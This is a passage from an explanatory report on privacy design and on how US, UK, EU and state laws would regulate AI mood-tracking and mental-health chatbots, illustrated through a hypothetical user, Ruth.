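Storing Ruth's history on her phone protects it less than it appears to if the language model runs elsewhere. The app then has to send the relevant part of her history to the company with each message, and the company might log it. A model that runs on the phone avoids this, but is usually less capable. An encrypted backup to which only Ruth has the key would let her recover her history if she lost the phone, unless she lost the key as well.

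Keeping 30 days of messages instead of a year's reduces how many messages a single breach can expose by about 92%. But 30 days leaves little time to measure change. The restlessness study used 28 days just to establish each person's baseline. A company can avoid much of this problem by setting different limits for different data, such as deleting transcripts after 30 days but keeping daily ratings for a year.

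Separate consent works best when the chatbot asks for each permission as it becomes relevant. As Saubestre says, "Users agree to a privacy policy long before anyone contemplates a sale." The chatbot could ask Ruth about mood scores before it first calculates one, and about sharing when she first has someone to share with. If she refuses mood scores, she should still be able to chat and enter her own ratings.

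The memory page has to let Ruth view and delete the labels the app inferred about her as well as the facts she supplied. When she deletes a chat, the app could list the memories and scores that came from it and offer to remove them too. If she deletes a bad week, the chart should show a gap.

Transcripts reveal more about Ruth and other people in her life than anything else in the record, yet the mood estimates that software makes from them are often poor. Her own daily ratings take up almost no space, reveal far less and are a better basis for detecting change. A tracker that keeps the ratings and discards most of the conversation therefore loses less useful information than it might seem, although it can no longer ask about the argument behind a bad night.

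## Legal limits on tools that do not diagnose

A tracker that only stores and charts a user's own ratings is the kind least likely to count as a medical device. The rules generally get stricter as the software interprets more, but regulators differ on where the stricter rules begin. Some American states look mainly at who offers the tool.

### Wellness product or medical device in the United States

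US law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further in *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance revised in January, which says the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products meant only for general wellness, even if some of them are technically devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the software Congress excluded is exempt by statute, while these low-risk devices are exempt only because the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules, a choice it could reverse. Developers do not have to show that their product works in either case.

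Whether a tool counts as a wellness product or a medical one depends largely on what its maker claims. Managing stress and tracking sleep trends are wellness claims, while helping to treat an anxiety disorder is a medical claim. A wellness claim can mention a condition if it links the condition to healthy habits in cautious terms. One of the FDA's examples is software that records sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety". Mood is not on the FDA's list of wellness functions, so the safest way for a maker to keep a mood tracker in the wellness category is to describe it as a tool for stress or sleep.

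What the software displays also matters. In January the FDA added conditions for products that use sensors to estimate bodily values such as heart rate variability. These products can show trends, personal baselines and summaries over time. They must not refer to diagnostic thresholds, prompt specific clinical action, or screen for or monitor a disease. They can tell a user that seeing a professional could be helpful, as long as they don't name a condition, call the reading abnormal or send continuing alerts to manage a disease.

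The FDA wrote those conditions for sensors, so applying them to a chatbot that reads text is an inference, but they are the closest thing to an official test of wording. The earlier message told Ruth that she has slept three hours a night for ten days and should discuss the change with a doctor this week. It might pass because it names no disorder or threshold, although "this week" comes close to directing her care. A message that said "Your PHQ-9 score is 12. It would be worth seeing someone for a full assessment" would probably fail, because it reports a clinical score and screens her for depression.

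### The FDA's advisory meeting and its 2026 decisions

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members thought it could give people earlier and wider access to therapy. But they wanted a clinician to first examine each patient, partly to check for physical causes such as a metabolic condition, and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also doubted that waiting lists, which the Therabot trial used, were a good comparison for trials.

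The FDA then asked about a version sold without a prescription that would diagnose and treat depression on its own. Committee members were more comfortable with it for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe ones. They suggested that trials might have to show it performs as well as a product with human involvement. They also wanted a clear separation between wellness and medical care, especially for children, to prevent "scope creep". The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, so it offered little guidance on assistants such as ChatGPT.

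The FDA has still not authorized a generative AI product for a mental health condition. In September, *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app company, found none among 1,614 authorizations of AI-enabled devices. But the agency has cleared a diabetes app that uses a language model to talk to patients. Steptoe's *The FDA cleared its first patient facing LLM* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin doses under a doctor's plan, and the model only handles the conversation. A mood tracker could work similarly, with a standard questionnaire producing the score and the model discussing it with the user.

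In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes its central idea as a grid in which risk rises as software moves from giving information to acting by itself, and as wrong outputs have more serious consequences. The discussion paper does not settle which functions count as devices, the question that matters most for a wellness chatbot. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the discussion paper changes no policy, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

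A pilot programme called TEMPO has more immediate effects. It lets manufacturers ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements while they supply devices through a new Medicare payment model, and one of the eligible areas is depression or anxiety (FDA, *TEMPO digital health devices pilot*). Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic, whose tool NHS patients used alongside group therapy, will offer spoken AI therapy and collect data on safety and outcomes. Moen notes that devices in the pilot must accompany clinician-supervised outpatient treatment.

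SonderMind, the other mental health company in the pilot, plans an app for use alongside therapy or medication. According to MedTech Dive, people experiencing suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder should not use it. It is easier to exclude people at enrolment than to notice when someone becomes manic after enrolling.

### The UK's two questions

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, generally treats software as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose and does enough with the data. This test comes from its guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, last updated in July 2026.

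A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as screening or monitoring, for symptoms that could be severe enough to diagnose. This includes tracking anxiety levels over time but not tracking an athlete's mental performance. A product for "low mood" has a medical purpose if the maker implies that people with depression could use it. Including the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and letting people continue using the product whatever their score also suggests a medical purpose.

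The MHRA considers a product's marketing and actual use as well as any disclaimer, so a disclaimer alone doesn't settle whether the product is a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a company promises only better wellbeing on its website, but it suggests on social media that the product reduces the risk of depression, or family doctors regularly recommend the product for moderate depression. The company must then either comply with the device rules or remove the claims and make sure nobody is using the product medically.

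The second question is what the software does with the data. These pairs, adapted from the MHRA's examples, show how small the difference can be.

| Low functionality | High functionality |
|---|---|
| A PHQ-9 form whose total the user can easily check | A symptom checker that ranks possible conditions |
| A graph of those totals over time | The same graph with red flags for unusually high scores |
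| Passing every message to a human coach | Giving the coach a list of high-risk users |
| A fixed sign-in form | A generative AI chatbot that asks for the same details |

To keep a calculation in the left-hand column, the maker must show through user studies that typical users can spot a wrong score without a calculator. The red flags are a crude version of the control charts that predicted some relapses, so they help Ruth tell a bad week from her usual variation, but they can also make her diary a medical device. AI companions and coaches always have high functionality, so they count as medical devices if they have a medical purpose.

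Software that qualifies as a medical device doesn't always need outside review. In Great Britain, makers of the lowest-risk devices, Class I, certify their own products. Software that allows a direct diagnosis is in Class IIa and needs approval from an independent body. The MHRA warns that for products aimed at the public, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough to put them in Class IIa. The EU's device regulation, which also applies in Northern Ireland, puts almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device in Class IIa or above.

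### Whom the Illinois law binds

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, regulates therapy as well as technology and contains two sets of prohibitions that apply to different people.

Illinois law bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" could cover many wellness apps, but the law exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. Its exemption for peer support is unlikely to apply to a chatbot, since it covers services by people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction.

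The rule on emotions applies only to licensed professionals, who may not allow AI to "detect emotions or mental states". These professionals include psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, and advanced practice psychiatric nurses. The definition excludes physicians, so the rule does not apply to psychiatrists. It also does not apply to a company that runs a mood tracker with no licensed professional involved, although the company still cannot offer therapy.

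Ruth's wellness app may therefore label her message as sadness, even though her psychologist is not allowed to use the same software to do so. The psychologist also may not let AI communicate therapeutically with Ruth, make independent therapeutic decisions, or produce a treatment plan without the psychologist's review and approval. A supervised chatbot that supports patients between sessions would have difficulty complying with the ban on therapeutic communication, because such communication includes offering empathy or reassurance to a client in distress.

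The Act lets professionals use AI to analyse anonymized data for signs of progress, if they review the results. It does not define "detect", but software that adds up a client's nine PHQ-9 answers probably doesn't count as detecting anything. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

### Other states

Nevada, Utah, California and New York have chosen different combinations of bans and duties.

| State | Main rule | Who must comply |
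|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AI may not practise as a mental health professional | Those offering the AI, and professionals who use it |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal if they make the required disclosures | Suppliers of those chatbots |
| California | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are not human and have mental health safety protocols | Companion operators |
| California | AI may not imply that a licensed health professional is providing its output | Developers and deployers |
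| New York | AI companions must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not human | Companion operators |

MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* groups Nevada's 2025 law with the Illinois one. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* presents Utah as the alternative to a ban. The two California rules come from separate laws. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health* notes that the companion law places no duties on mental health providers. According to the National Law Review, California lets people sue if a violation of the companion law injures them, but New York does not.

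Whether a chatbot remembers past sessions can determine whether the New York law applies to it. The law's definition of an AI companion, which Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* quotes in part, covers systems that simulate a continuing relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Whatever its maker calls it, a chatbot that asks a user each evening how she has been since a quarrel does all three.

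Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that five states joined Illinois and Nevada in restricting AI therapy that year. Colorado's law, in effect since August, bans AI therapy chatbots and limits how psychologists, counsellors and other therapists may use AI. Maine prohibited AI from providing therapy, and Tennessee and Idaho barred chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. In June, Rhode Island enacted two laws, one on chatbots and suicidal thoughts and the other on AI in mental health treatment, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026).

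More states are also passing laws on companion chatbots. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts about a dozen states with such a law by mid-2026, though Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. A company offering one chatbot nationwide has to follow all of these laws or block users in some states.

### Text and voice under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about their bodies or behaviour. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the European Commission's guidelines exclude software that infers emotions only from written text from the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. The ban does cover a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through their voices. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU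 AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) adds that keystrokes count as biometric data. Software that infers irritation from how hard or fast someone types "fine, whatever" would therefore count as emotion recognition, while software that uses only the words would not.

Systems such as PAIR are harder to classify because they turn speech into text before estimating mood. They arguably count as text-based, although the user is speaking. The legal distinction also doesn't depend on how much a method reveals, since a year of typed messages could reveal far more about Ruth than a minute of her voice.

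The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Marassi (2025), in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so courts could read the Act differently. An employer could offer staff a text-based mood chatbot without breaching the ban, but a version that analysed their voices would need an exception. A company that denies any medical purpose to avoid the medical device rules would have difficulty claiming the medical exception.

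Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment to the Act postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education doesn't cover a voice-based mood tracker for private use, and the high-risk requirements won't apply to it until the new date. Data protection law, with its stricter rules for health data, already applies to both text and voice.

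### Three products under the same rules

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to three versions of Ruth's tracker. These are interpretations rather than legal rulings, and small changes in marketing or design could alter them.

| | Mood diary with summaries | Chatbot that estimates PHQ-9 scores | Chatbot that alerts a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Wellness product, if its claims stay with stress or sleep | Probably a device | Probably a device |
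| MHRA | Not a device without a medical purpose | Device | Device |
| Illinois | Probably self-help | The company may be offering therapy | A psychologist may not let AI infer the client's state |
| EU emotion rules | Do not cover ratings or text | Cover voice but not text | Cover voice but not text |

Whether the UK device rules apply to the diary depends on how it produces the summaries. If it plots Ruth's own ratings on a simple graph, it could stay outside the rules even with a medical purpose. If a language model writes the summaries, the MHRA would class that as high functionality, and to stay outside the rules the maker would have to ensure the product doesn't address clinical symptoms at all.

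A "not a diagnosis" label would change little for the second product. Its PHQ-9 estimate is a measure of depressive symptoms, and users can't check how a model derived it from their conversations. It makes sense to treat the ordinary questionnaire differently, since Ruth can add up the nine answers herself.

The third product has the most human oversight but also faces the most restrictions. US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions, but only if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which would be difficult with an opaque risk score. In the UK, forwarding all of Ruth's messages to her clinician would count as low functionality, but picking out the worrying ones would not. In Illinois, an alert that goes off when Ruth reports suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire looks legally safer for her psychologist than one that infers them from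 her wording, though the second kind might catch something she left out.

### Avoiding scrutiny and losing access

Critics argue that companies can escape scrutiny through how they label their products. RAPS's *Medical groups make recommendations* quotes a speaker who wanted "clear, enforceable standards" for digital tools, whether companies sell them as entertainment, consumer products or treatment. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* says users may not know the difference between a regulated device and a wellness product. The two can be hard to tell apart because they could run on the same model and give the same replies.

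The criticism is less persuasive when a product displays a depression score, because both regulators consider more than the disclaimer. It applies best to general assistants, whose makers claim no medical purpose, so even a reply such as "that sounds like depression" may never bring them under device law. The UK approach of checking actual use could help, but only if someone monitors that use and acts on the findings.

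Strict rules also have drawbacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI companies, which have an interest in lighter rules. But the FDA (2025) also told its advisory committee that there are too few mental health providers and that new devices might help fill the gap. Banning chatbots would not make therapy more affordable for the people who rely on them because they can't afford a therapist.

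A ban might not stop people from using AI. It is easiest to enforce against companies that openly offer therapy, and their users can switch to a general assistant that doesn't. They could then lose whatever safeguards the specialised product had, though the average benefit they would give up is probably modest.

There is a case for basing legal duties on what a product does. Any chatbot that people use for emotional support should be required to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond properly to suicidal thoughts, as New York and California already require of companion chatbots. Neither duty takes support away from anyone. Requiring clinical evidence is more expensive, and makes most sense once the software tells people something about their health that they can't check.

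The Illinois rule on detecting emotions is harder to defend on these grounds. It stops a psychologist who knows Ruth from using a mood estimate, while an app with no clinician can show her the same estimate unreviewed. Legislators had reason to worry that therapists would trust these estimates too much, given how inaccurate they can be. But the Act allows AI to work from recorded sessions if the client consents in writing and the professional remains fully responsible for the output. Illinois could have applied the same conditions to mood estimates.
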